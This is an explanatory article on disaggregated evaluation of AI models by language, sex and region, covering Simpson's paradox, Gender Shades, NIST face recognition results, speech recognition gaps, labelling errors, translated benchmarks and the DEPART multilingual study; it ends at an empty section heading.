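# Disaggregated Evaluation of AI Models by Language, Sex and Region

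## What disaggregated evaluation is and how an average hides a gap

A disaggregated evaluation measures and reports an AI system's performance separately for each group, instead of giving one figure for everyone. The groups may be speakers of different languages, women and men, or people in different regions, and the system may be anything from a face classifier to a chatbot. Researchers and companies run these evaluations because a system can do well on average but badly for some of its users. In a recent example, *DEPART* (2026) compared language models across many languages and found that mean scores rose with every step up in a language's digital resources.

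Most evaluations of AI models use benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines a benchmark as a standardised test or metric for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Capability benchmarks measure what a system can do, such as answer exam questions or transcribe speech, while safety benchmarks measure whether it avoids harm, for instance by counting how many dangerous requests a chatbot fulfils. Both usually produce an aggregate score, a single number averaged over all test items or all groups. A group here is any set of people or test items that share a language, a sex or a region. A gap is the difference between two groups on a stated metric, normally in percentage points. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 65% in Swahili has a gap of 15 points.

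There is more than one way to average. If group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the test items and scores $s_g$, the ordinary aggregate score is

$$A = \sum_g w_g s_g,$$

so large groups dominate it. The macro-average is the plain mean of the group scores, $M = \frac{1}{K}\sum_g s_g$ for $K$ groups, and counts every group equally whatever its size.

All these numbers are estimates, since no test covers everything that people might ask of a system. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the sample, that shows how precise the estimate is. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its score is 80% and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 86%. With 1,600 correct out of 2,000, the interval narrows to about 78% to 82%. The "95%" means that over many repeated samples, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true score. By convention, a gap is statistically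 significant if one at least that large would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time when the two groups really fare the same. Scores of 80% and 76% differ significantly with 2,000 separate questions per group, but not with 200. The exact calculation depends partly on whether both groups faced the same questions. A significant gap can still be too small to matter, because a big enough test will make even a trivial gap significant.

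### What an average can hide

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. A system is tested on 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, and it gets every A item right and every B item wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which hides a 100-percentage-point gap between the groups.

More generally, if a group supplies a share $w$ of the items, a system can fail on all of them and still score $1-w$ overall. A language with 2% of the items could therefore score zero while the overall score is 98%. The macro-average in the example is 50%, which at least suggests a problem. But a system that got half the items right in each group would also have a macro-average of 50%, so reweighting is no substitute for reporting the group scores. The right weights depend on what the score is for.

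Averages also mislead about change. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the items and group B 20%. The old version of a model scores 90 for A and 60 for B:

$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 60 = 84.$$

The new version scores 94 and 54:

$$0.8 \times 94 + 0.2 \times 54 = 86.$$

The weighted average has risen by two points, but group B has lost six, and the gap between the groups has widened from 30 points to 40. The macro-average has fallen from 75 to 74. With these weights, a four-point gain for A raises the weighted average unless B loses 16 points or more. A developer who looks only at the weighted average would ship the new version as an improvement.

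In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models from 2023 and 2024 to show less gender bias. They used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, from age to religion, to score the models before and after this training. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the only correct answer is some version of "unknown", and the other half contain enough information to determine the answer. Pooled over both halves, accuracy improved for most attributes. On the ambiguous half, however, all three models got significantly worse on questions about physical appearance, and there were losses on sexual orientation and disability too. A model has only stereotypes to rely on when it answers the ambiguous questions, so the pooled improvement hid a loss where it arguably mattered most.

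Gaps can also cancel out. Imagine a speech system that is 8 points more accurate for women than for men on phone calls, and 8 points less accurate for women in meetings. If women and men are each tested on equal numbers of calls and meetings, the pooled gap is zero, and an evaluator who looks only at that figure will report that the system treats the sexes alike. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) documents a real cancellation of this sort, though between kinds of test item rather than kinds of people. It examines how scores for predicting the next step in a conversation change when parts of the same conversation appear in both the training and the test data. For a simple word-based classifier, scores on items where the conversation continued in the same vein and items where it changed course moved in opposite directions in all three collections of dialogues. The pooled score fell slightly in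 two collections and rose in the third, depending mostly on which effect was larger.

The mix of items can also decide which model looks better. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs swapped ranks between science questions and questions on art and sports, so a test-maker can change the ranking of the same models by adding more questions on one subject. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) addresses this issue in public leaderboards and proposes letting users set their own priorities and see how the models rank on them.

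Averages are sometimes good summaries. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) compared overall scores with subfield scores for the Qwen3 family of models. In biology, the models' ranking in the subfields almost always matched their overall ranking, so the average was a fair description. In physics, however, the smallest model had an overall score of 24.5% but scored 56.5% on quantum mechanics, where a larger model scored 34.8%. An evaluator can't tell whether an average hides such differences without breaking down the scores.

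### Simpson's paradox

A pooled comparison can point the opposite way from every one of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2004) describes how an association between two variables can "consistently be inverted in each subpopulation". The table below shows how many recordings a speech system transcribed correctly in an invented test with 100 recordings of men and 100 of women.

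| | Men | Women | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet recordings | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | Women, by 5 points |
| Noisy recordings | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | Women, by 10 points |
| All recordings | 82 of 100 (82%) | 67 of 100 (67%) | Men, by 15 points |

The reversal comes entirely from the mix of quiet and noisy recordings. Most of the women's recordings were noisy, and therefore harder, while most of the men's were quiet. If each sex had half quiet and half noisy recordings, and the accuracy in each row stayed the same, women would lead by 77.5% to 70%.

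The 67% figure is still correct for the women in this sample, and if women really do record in noisier places, they do get worse transcripts. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the system handles women's voices worse.

The University of Toronto's *Confounding variables and Simpson's paradox* teaches the problem with a famous real case, graduate admission at Berkeley in the autumn of 1973. About 44% of 8,442 male applicants were admitted, against 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Each major made its own decisions, so investigators looked for the majors that discriminated against women, but they found no such bias when they compared applicants within each major. If men and women were admitted at about the same rate within each major, women must have applied more often to majors that rejected most of their applicants.

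### Where the practice comes from

Disaggregated evaluation has a precedent in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age, as Barocas and colleagues note. Researchers have published similar breakdowns for face recognition since the early 2000s, but *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the method widely known. It tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face in a photograph as male or female. Two face collections then in use were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

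Overall accuracy ran from 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rates, in per cent, broke down like this:

| Program | Everyone | Women | Darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 34.7 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the faces and accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Breaking the results down by sex or skin type alone would have shown a problem but understated it. This is clearest for Face++, which misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so almost all of those errors were on women's faces.

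Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether the gap arose because the African portraits were of lower quality. They repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were sharp, consistent and included people of both skin types. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, so image quality cannot be the whole explanation. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the study had led the three companies to address the disparities, and one of them later gave up face-based AI.

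People soon cited *Gender Shades* as evidence against face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. *Gender Shades* had tested a different task, guessing the sex of one face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition on a far larger scale. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. They separately measured false positives, which match two different people, and false negatives, which fail to match two pictures of one person. False-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

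Reporting false negatives and false positives separately matters because they harm different people. When someone unlocks a phone, a false negative means they have to try again. In a search for passport fraud, a false positive can lead to a false accusation. A single "accuracy" figure for each group would have combined the two kinds of error.

The NIST team also declined to average results over algorithms. It compared doing so to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. False positives were generally high for East Asian faces, but a number of algorithms developed in China showed the reverse, and a few algorithms that search a whole database had no detectable differences in false positives. A buyer uses one algorithm and can learn little about it from an average over 189.

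In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) applied disaggregated evaluation to speech recognition. They transcribed interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans using services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They then measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Averaged over the five services, the rate was 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Black men had the highest rate, at 0.41. Every service made more errors on black speakers, including the most accurate one (0.27 against 0.15).

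The standard errors were 0.004 and 0.003, which give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.34 to 0.36 and 0.18 to 0.20. These intervals are probably too narrow for speakers in general, because the 2,141 audio snippets for each race came from only a few dozen people, and one person's snippets tend to resemble each other. But the intervals are so far apart that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

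The same study shows that a group's score is itself an average and can also hide differences. On average, the error rate for black speakers was a little under twice that for white speakers. But if a transcript counts as unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the black speakers' snippets were unusable, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers', a ratio of about fourteen to one. The second comparison is likely more relevant to someone who depends on dictation software.

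### Performance gaps and other harms

All of these studies count errors, but a system can also harm a group without making an error. A chatbot that makes every nurse in its stories a woman and every surgeon a man may serve male and female users equally well, in which case comparing scores by sex will show no gap. Barocas and colleagues treat performance disparities as just one type of fairness-related harm, and set aside output that stereotypes, demeans or erases people. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, draw the same line between unequal outcomes and biased associations. To measure a performance gap, an evaluator needs a standard of success and a way to tell which group each item or user belongs to, but measuring stereotyping means examining how the output portrays people, whoever asked for it.

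The harms overlap in people's lives. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African American users of speech recognition and found that its failures left them feeling othered. Users may see the errors behind a higher word error rate as a sign of who the product is for.

Developers publish little on either kind of harm. Reuel and colleagues graded 186 reports that developers issued with their models, on a scale where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention and 3 a detailed account. For performance disparities, the average in the first three quarters of 2025 was between 0.55 and 0.82, below the score for a vague mention. Across all seven social impacts in the study, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison somewhat favors the outside evaluations, because the team found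 many of them by searching for these topics.

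## Choosing the question, the groups and the test data

An evaluator has to make many choices before testing anything, and these choices can determine the result. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative AI, reports that different test protocols led to opposite verdicts on the same model. Barocas and colleagues discuss the choices in roughly the order an evaluator faces them, starting with the goal of the evaluation.

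Some evaluators want only to show that a gap exists, as the American Civil Liberties Union did with Amazon's face recognition, while others also look for the cause. The question may concern particular people, such as the defendants whose risk scores the news organisation ProPublica examined, or anyone who might use the system. Studying particular people is usually easier, because the results don't have to hold for anyone else.

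Developers can evaluate a system before release and examine its parts. Outside evaluators may be more credible, but they usually have to wait for the release and can see only the system's inputs and outputs. They can still sometimes work out which part is at fault. A speech recogniser, for example, has one model for sounds and another for sequences of words. Koenecke and colleagues compared black and white speakers saying the same words and still found more errors for the black speakers, which suggested that the problem was in the model for sounds.

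Testing one part of a system can also miss problems in the whole system. Before a program can identify a face, another program has to find it in the picture, and a test that uses only pictures where this step succeeded will miss the people for whom it failed. For a chatbot, the whole system includes the instructions and filters that a company adds to the model. Laboratory tests give the evaluator control over the inputs. Tests in real use also show how people around the system affect the outcome, such as a guard who overrules a face scanner, but they cost more and outsiders often can't arrange them.

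Evaluators tend to choose groups that already face disadvantage, since worse service would add to it. They also have to account for other things that affect performance. Suppose a face recogniser makes more errors on people wearing glasses. Testing only people without glasses removes that effect from the comparison, but it would also hide whether glasses cause more errors for women than for men. Testing people with and without glasses and reporting both results is more informative.

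The metric should reflect the harm. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the gap is only 9 percentage points, but non-binary people face ten times the risk. Reporting the same result as 99% and 90% accuracy makes the tenfold difference harder to see.

### Confirmatory and exploratory evaluations

A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis that the evaluator stated in advance, and accounts for other factors that could explain a gap between groups. An exploratory evaluation looks through groups and conditions for anything unusual. If an evaluator makes 20 comparisons between groups that fare the same, about one will look statistically significant by chance. An exploratory finding is therefore a reason to test again on new data, while a confirmatory finding can support a claim about the system.

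Confirmatory evaluations need plenty of data on every group, so they are most feasible when there are few groups and few complicating factors. Barocas and colleagues think most well-known disaggregated evaluations are really exploratory. *Gender Shades*, for instance, kept pose and lighting fairly constant but did not account for age, facial expression or glasses. The gaps it found are too large to dismiss because of these omissions, but the omissions make it harder to identify what caused the gaps.

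### Three ways to compare groups

One approach is to give the system the same item in several versions. A translation changes the language, and a counterfactual swap changes only a group signal such as a name or pronoun. If nothing else changes, any difference in the answers must come from that change or from randomness in the model. In practice, other things often change too. A translator working into French has to choose between "fatigué" and "fatiguée" for "tired", so a prompt that doesn't reveal the user's sex in English may do so in French. Names can suggest class and ethnicity as well as gender.

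In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how much results depend on the way a user's race or gender is signalled. They sent three language models 14.8 million prompts asking whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether some treatment was illegal. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The team signalled gender through a first name, a direct statement or a record of earlier chats, and race through any of these or through dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals of gender gave statistically clear gaps in opposite directions. A test with one signal would have disagreed with the direction most signals gave in 22.6% of cases for gender and 32.4% for race. Many of the gaps were small, though, and were detectable because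 each signal had up to a million prompts.

Models also often fail to detect a signal of the user's group. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified black users in 99.3% of the prompts that stated their race, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% of those that signalled it with a name and under 2% of those that signalled it through earlier chats. If swapping names doesn't change a model's answers, the model may not have connected the name with a group. On the other hand, OLMo-2, a smaller model, never identified a user as black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. OLMo-2 was probably reacting to the wording itself.

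*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven models. Groups differed significantly in 20 of 24 comparisons when the user's message stated an identity, in 9 when the prompt included a real person's earlier chats, and in only 1 when a name appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. People rarely state their sex before asking a question, so tests that rely on such statements may overstate the problem. Name swaps may understate it, since models can also respond to the way a person writes (*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, 2025). It is safer to use several signals and report the results for each separately.

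An evaluator can instead use different items for each group, such as exam questions originally written in Hausa for Nigerian students. These show whether a system can handle what people there need, which a translated American test may not. But if a model scores 70% on the Hausa exam and 80% on an English one, the gap may just reflect a harder Hausa exam.

Records of real use show how a system performed in practice, but different groups may use it for different things. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to judge users' satisfaction from their next messages. Satisfied reactions outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than seven to one in conversations about self-expression, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for images and other media. People with typically male names were relatively more likely to ask for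 technical help and media. A raw comparison could therefore make men look less satisfied even if ChatGPT served both sexes equally well on every topic. Records also leave out people who gave up on the system because it served them badly.

### Labelling the groups

Evaluators can get group labels from several sources, all of which introduce errors.

| Source of the label | What it records | Typical error |
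|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How people describe themselves | Some decline to answer, and they may differ from the rest |
| Official records | The category an institution assigned | It may conflict with how the person identifies |
| Identity stated in a test prompt | The group the tester chose | Real users seldom state it |
| First name | The gender most common among people with that name | Wrong or missing labels, more often in some regions |
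| Account country | Where the user registered | Migrants and travellers end up in the wrong group |

Self-report is the most valid source for how people identify, but it is often impractical for large datasets, as *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* notes in explaining why it relied on names. In *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) checked three tools that infer gender from names against the self-reported gender of 11,999 marathon finishers. The most accurate, NamSor, mislabelled 0.4% of Europeans but 12.8% of Asians.

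Mislabelling shrinks a gap, because it puts some men among the women and some women among the men. If the groups are equal in size, a share $e$ of each is mislabelled, and the errors are unrelated to how well the system works for a person, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-2e) \times \text{true gap}.$$

NamSor's error rates would make a true gap of 10 points between women and men appear as 9.9 points in Europe and 7.4 in Asia. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the system treats the sexes more equally in Asia.

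Discarding uncertain labels creates another problem, because the people who drop out are not a random sample. When Sebo and colleagues kept only labels with at least 90% confidence, NamSor's error rate on the remaining names fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners no longer had a label. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022), a study of public transport in Washington, kept a low cut-off because a stricter one would have disproportionately removed women and riders of colour. In *Inferring gender from first names*, 43.8% of the cancer researchers of undetermined gender had hyphenated Asian names, compared with 3.8% of the others. Evaluators should therefore also report scores for the "unknown" group and its size in each region.

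Tools that infer gender from names usually allow only two genders. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) used one as the first step in labelling computer scientists, and the procedure mislabelled all 15 who described themselves as non-binary. Leaving non-binary people out can hide gaps. Weeber and colleagues found strong differences between non-binary users and men or women in six of eight tasks, mainly when the prompt stated the user's gender.

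Whether to record sex or gender depends on what the evaluation is testing. Sex can change the right answer to a medical question, while a test of whether a chatbot talks down to users with feminine names is about gender.

Language is a poor proxy for region. Spanish speakers live in Spain, Mexico and the United States, and a Nigerian might write to a chatbot in English, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. Models also react differently to language and region. Weeber and colleagues cite an experiment by Esin Durmus and colleagues in which a model's answers came closer to a population's views when the researchers asked it to take that country's perspective than when they addressed it in that population's language. An evaluator interested in both language and region should record each separately.

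Collecting group labels also carries risks. Barocas and colleagues warn that a dataset recording who belongs to which group can harm the people in it, and that some people may not want the evaluation at all. Chatterji and colleagues did not read users' messages or report results for groups of fewer than 100 users.

### Intersectional groups and small cells

A system may work well for women and for Hausa speakers but badly for women who speak Hausa. People who share two or more such characteristics form an intersectional group, and *Gender Shades* showed why these groups need scores of their own. The difficulty is that the data run out quickly. Divide 2,000 test cases evenly and there are 1,000 for each of two sexes, but only 100 for each combination of sex and one of ten languages. Adding five regions leaves

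$$\frac{2{,}000}{2 \times 10 \times 5} = 20$$

cases per cell. If a system gets 16 of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to tell a good system from a poor one. If each case came from a different user, the 100-user rule would suppress every cell.

Real data won't divide evenly among the cells either, since few Hausa speakers live in Latin America. Getting 200 cases in every cell would take 20,000 cases, so it makes sense to choose a few important combinations in advance and collect more data on those. Statistical models can also improve estimates for small cells by using data from related cells. Swaps and translations largely avoid the problem because every question can appear in every version, although each added language needs its own translation.

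### What gets in the way

Madaio, Egede and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies for *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022). Most teams had no standard metric to start from. One team tracked how often users accepted its text suggestions, but a member said usage did not measure success. On a fraud detection team, the fraud specialists wanted a strict model and the business side wanted a lenient one. The business side won, and the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag had no part in the discussion.

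Teams relied on their own experience to choose groups and seldom consulted the people most likely to be badly served. Some prioritized problems that were easy to fix, such as poor performance on British English, or that were likely to cause bad publicity. Almost every team's company ranked markets in tiers by business opportunity, so people in lower-tier markets could wait years for a feature. Privacy rules often made it hard to collect demographic data. Several teams considered collecting it from colleagues, though one practitioner noted that this would only cover people who type and talk like the system's builders. Some teams had no budget for extra testing.

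The participants were volunteers, many of them working on language technology, so the study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are. But *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews, reports similar obstacles: unclear definitions of fairness, poor data, opaque models and no consistent way to evaluate them.

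### A specification for a health-advice assistant

Suppose a company plans to launch a health-advice assistant in Nigeria and Niger. Many people in both countries speak Hausa, while English is common in Nigeria and French in Niger. The evaluation might look like this:

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Main hypothesis | In Nigeria, the assistant misses more urgent cases in Hausa than in English |
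| Exploratory questions | All other comparisons by language, country and gender |
| Evaluator and timing | The developer, before launch, with outside doctors grading the answers |
| System | The whole app, including its instructions and filters |
| Groups | English in Nigeria, Hausa in Nigeria, Hausa in Niger and French in Niger, each broken down by gender |
| Same items in every version | 800 descriptions of symptoms, half of them urgent, where doctors agree that the right advice doesn't depend on sex |
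| Gender signals | None where grammar allows; a statement that the user is a woman, a man or non-binary; a typical woman's or man's name |
| Native items | 400 questions from each language and country, by writers who report their own sex and gender |
| Real use | A pilot with volunteers who can decline to give their sex or gender |
| Metrics | The share of urgent cases where the assistant fails to advise urgent care, and the share of other cases where it advises urgent care needlessly |

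Each of the 800 descriptions is tested in four combinations of language and country and in six gender versions, which requires 19,200 answers. Comparing Hausa with English within Nigeria keeps the country constant, and comparing Hausa across the two countries keeps the language constant. Before testing, the company should write down how large a gap would delay the launch.

The assistant needs a separate test for conditions that affect the sexes differently, because giving women and men the same advice about them could be a mistake. Weeber and colleagues give the example of extreme tiredness and nausea, which are symptoms of a heart attack for many women but might not be an emergency for most men.

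## Measuring capability by language

Researchers usually compare a model's abilities across languages with a parallel benchmark, a test whose items are the same in every language and are usually translated from English. This avoids comparing a hard Hausa exam with an easy English one, as long as translation doesn't change how hard the questions are. Native benchmarks, such as INCLUDE-2.0, avoid translation by using questions originally written in the language and place being tested.

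### Translating an exam

Many parallel benchmarks start from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English test of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects, many of them from practice material for American exams. Three of the best known are:

| Benchmark | Starting point | Languages | Who translated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | MMLU | 14 besides English | Professional translators hired by OpenAI |
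| Global-MMLU | MMLU | 42 including English | Translation software, with professionals and volunteers correcting part of the output |
| MMLU-ProX | MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options | 29 including English | Language models, with experts reviewing the output |

A translation error can make a test question unanswerable. For example, an accounting exam might include this question: "A firm holds an average stock worth $40,000, and the goods it sold cost $200,000. How many times did its stock turn over?" The answer is five. A Spanish translator who takes "stock" to mean shares will write "acciones" instead of "existencias", which turns the item into a question about share trading that can't be answered from the figures given. Five is still marked as the correct answer, so a model that guesses the original English may be marked right, while one that takes the Spanish at face value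 probably won't.

A few such items are enough to create a gap. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of sound questions correctly in both languages, translation ruins a share $e$ of the items, and the model gets a share $g$ of the ruined ones right by guessing. Then

$$\text{false gap} = e\,(a-g).$$

If a model has 85% accuracy and translation errors ruin 8% of items, leaving it to guess among four options on those, the false gap is $0.08 \times (0.85-0.25)$, or 4.8 points. At 95% accuracy, it grows to 5.6 points. So as models improve and real gaps shrink, translation errors are likely to account for more of the remaining gap. An evaluator who finds a gap of a few points in a strong model should have native speakers read a sample of the questions the model missed before attributing the gap to the model.

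Even a perfectly translated benchmark can test knowledge that matters little to speakers of the target language. Global-MMLU classifies 28% of MMLU questions as needing culturally specific knowledge, and about 85% of those that need geographical knowledge as concerning North America or Europe. A question about the US Constitution still tests American law when it is translated into flawless Hindi. Such questions can overstate or understate the gap between languages. Models have probably been trained on far more text about American law in English than in Hindi, so the gap on these questions may be larger than on anything Hindi speakers usually ask. But a model may also do poorly on Indian tenancy law in every language, and a translated American exam won't show this.

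Developers often report MMMLU results as one average across languages, so a buyer who wants to serve Yoruba speakers should ask for the Yoruba score.

### How far scores fall in languages with fewer resources

*DEPART*, published in May 2026 by a team mostly at Microsoft Research India, is one of the more thorough attempts to measure language gaps and find their causes. The team tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 15 benchmarks covering up to 63 languages. Nine benchmarks mainly test knowledge, which the team calls understanding, and six test reasoning, such as school mathematics and common sense. The team sorted the languages into five tiers by how much text, labelled data and software exists for each. The lowest tiers contain the clearest examples of low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training or testing models.

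| Resource tier | Understanding | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fewest resources) | 43.2% | 38.2% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 45.8% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 53.6% | 52.7% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 54.2% | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| 5 (most resources) | 68.0% | 71.4% | 69.6% |

English appears to be the only language in the top tier, according to a note in the paper's appendix. The last step in the table is therefore the gap between English and the other languages, on tests mostly written in English, and is weak evidence about well-resourced languages in general.

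Raw averages like these can also mislead because different languages appear in different benchmarks. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025), Haitian Creole appeared in only one of the 11 datasets, a common-sense test so easy that GPT-4 scored 99.6 on the English version. A plain average put Haitian Creole among the ten best-served languages, but it fell to 34th after they adjusted for the difficulty of the test.

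*DEPART* dealt with this by rescaling scores within each benchmark before comparing tiers. The order of the tiers stayed the same, and all ten pairwise differences between them were statistically significant for both understanding and reasoning. Largely the same languages were hard for all seven models. The median agreement between the models' language rankings across benchmarks was about 0.75, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

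The team takes this agreement as evidence that the gaps are systematic, and they surely aren't random noise. But a bad translation lowers every model's score, so agreement between models can't rule out translation errors. Five of the nine understanding benchmarks are versions of MMLU. It is somewhat reassuring that combinations of benchmark and language explained only about 4% of the variation in scores once the team accounted for everything else it measured. An especially poor Swahili translation of one benchmark would show up in that 4%. But if translators handled a language badly in every benchmark, models would still appear to be weak in that language.

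### Where gaps have narrowed

The clearest narrowing is between English and other languages with plenty of resources. *DEPART* includes two models of very different size from the same family, Qwen3.5, as well as five others:

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 4 | English | Gap, English to tier 4 | Gap, English to tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 51.3% | 79.3% | 80.6% | 1.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.1% | 66.9% | 73.5% | 6.6 | 37.4 |
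| Aya Expanse 32B | 47.3% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 11.4 | 33.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.9% | 55.8% | 68.0% | 12.2 | 22.1 |
| Sarvam-105B | 51.4% | 61.7% | 74.7% | 13.0 | 23.3 |
| Sarvam-30B | 24.4% | 35.0% | 44.8% | 9.8 | 20.4 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 28.8% | 55.1% | 65.8% | 10.7 | 37.0 |

The larger Qwen model has almost closed the gap between English and tier 4 languages, but it still scores 29 points lower in tier 1 languages than in English. Its tier 1 score is 15 points higher than the smaller Qwen model's. Sarvam-30B has the smallest gap between English and tier 1 but the lowest scores in every tier, which is a good reason to always report the scores along with the gap. All seven models are less capable than the leading proprietary models, where the gaps may be a different size.

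Older studies also found that gaps shrank as models improved. Hu and colleagues compared three generations of OpenAI models, ending with GPT-4, and found that each was better overall and more even across languages than the one before. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested 11 models on questions in five subjects and 16 African languages. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, had the highest average accuracy and the smallest gaps between English and the African languages. However, a better model isn't always more even. GPT-4 scored higher than mBERT and mT5-Base, two much older models trained for the specific tasks, but its performance was less even across languages.

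### Splitting the variation in scores

A low score in Amharic could come from the language, from a weak model or from a hard benchmark. *DEPART* separates these with a hierarchical model, a statistical model that estimates several overlapping sources of variation at once. The simplest version treats each score as a sum of five parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + B + L + M + \text{noise}.$$

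Here $B$ is how easy the benchmark is, $L$ is how well models do in the language, $M$ is how good the model is, and the noise is whatever is left. The standard deviation of $L$, the typical distance between a language and the average language, was 7.8 points for understanding and 8.8 for reasoning.

The team then added facts about each language: its script, its family, its resource tier and three measures of its distance from English. If these facts predict which languages do badly, the unexplained variation between languages should shrink. It fell to 3.5 points for understanding and 2.1 for reasoning. The share of variance explained is one minus the squared ratio of the new figure to the old one, so for understanding it is roughly

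$$1-\left(\frac{3.5}{7.8}\right)^2 \approx 0.80.$$

*DEPART*'s own estimates, which account for uncertainty in both figures, are 79% for understanding and 92% for reasoning. The 90% intervals are wide, at 57% to 93% for understanding and 73% to 99% for reasoning.

These percentages are shares of the variation between languages, which is only part of the variation in scores. They may also be somewhat too high, because when only one language in the sample uses a script, the statistical model can attribute to the script any difference that is particular to that language. The team left translation and summarisation out of its main analysis for this reason, since nine of the ten scripts there were each used by a single language. The main analysis covers many more languages but probably still includes some scripts used by only one.

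As a check, the team trained a different kind of statistical model to predict scores left out of its training data, and its predictions were off by about 4 points for understanding and 7 for reasoning. This test is weaker than it sounds because the team left out a language's scores on one benchmark at a time, so the statistical model could still learn from that language's scores on other benchmarks.

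In a fuller version of its analysis, *DEPART* allowed for models that are unusually good at one benchmark or one language. For understanding, a model's general ability accounted for 66.7% of the variance, so a model that does well on one knowledge test tends to do well on others. For reasoning, general ability accounted for 12.7%, and particular pairings of model and benchmark accounted for 46.3%. For example, Aya Expanse 32B trailed the large Qwen model by 18 points on understanding but led it by 3 on reasoning. *DEPART* recommends reporting each benchmark separately, because a single "multilingual reasoning" score averages over differences larger than those between the models.

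Hu and colleagues had earlier used almost the same additive equation on 1,364 published scores from 13 models and model variants, to judge models as well as languages. The equation gives an expected score for each language and task, averaged over the models in the sample. They divide a model's actual score by this expected score, which makes results comparable across tests of different difficulty, and call the result the performance realisation ratio. They regard a model as fairer if its ratio varies less between languages. Their language rankings held up fairly well on two other collections of benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.79.

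However, the expected score depends on how well existing models do. If the typical model scores 80% in French and 40% in Yoruba, a new model with the same scores has a ratio of 1 in both languages and counts as perfectly even, despite a gap of 40 points. Hu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that equal scores are often unrealistic while languages have such unequal resources, so a model is fair if each language reaches what is currently achievable. This is a reasonable way to compare developers working with the same limited data, but a Yoruba speaker deciding whether to rely on the model's answers needs to know that it scores 40% in Yoruba.

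The earlier equation also has no term for a model that is unusually good or bad in one language. *DEPART* includes such a term and found that these pairings of model and language accounted for 7% of the variance in understanding and 9% in reasoning, or about 5 points for a typical pairing. A particular model may therefore not do well in Tamil even if models in general do.

### What might cause the gaps

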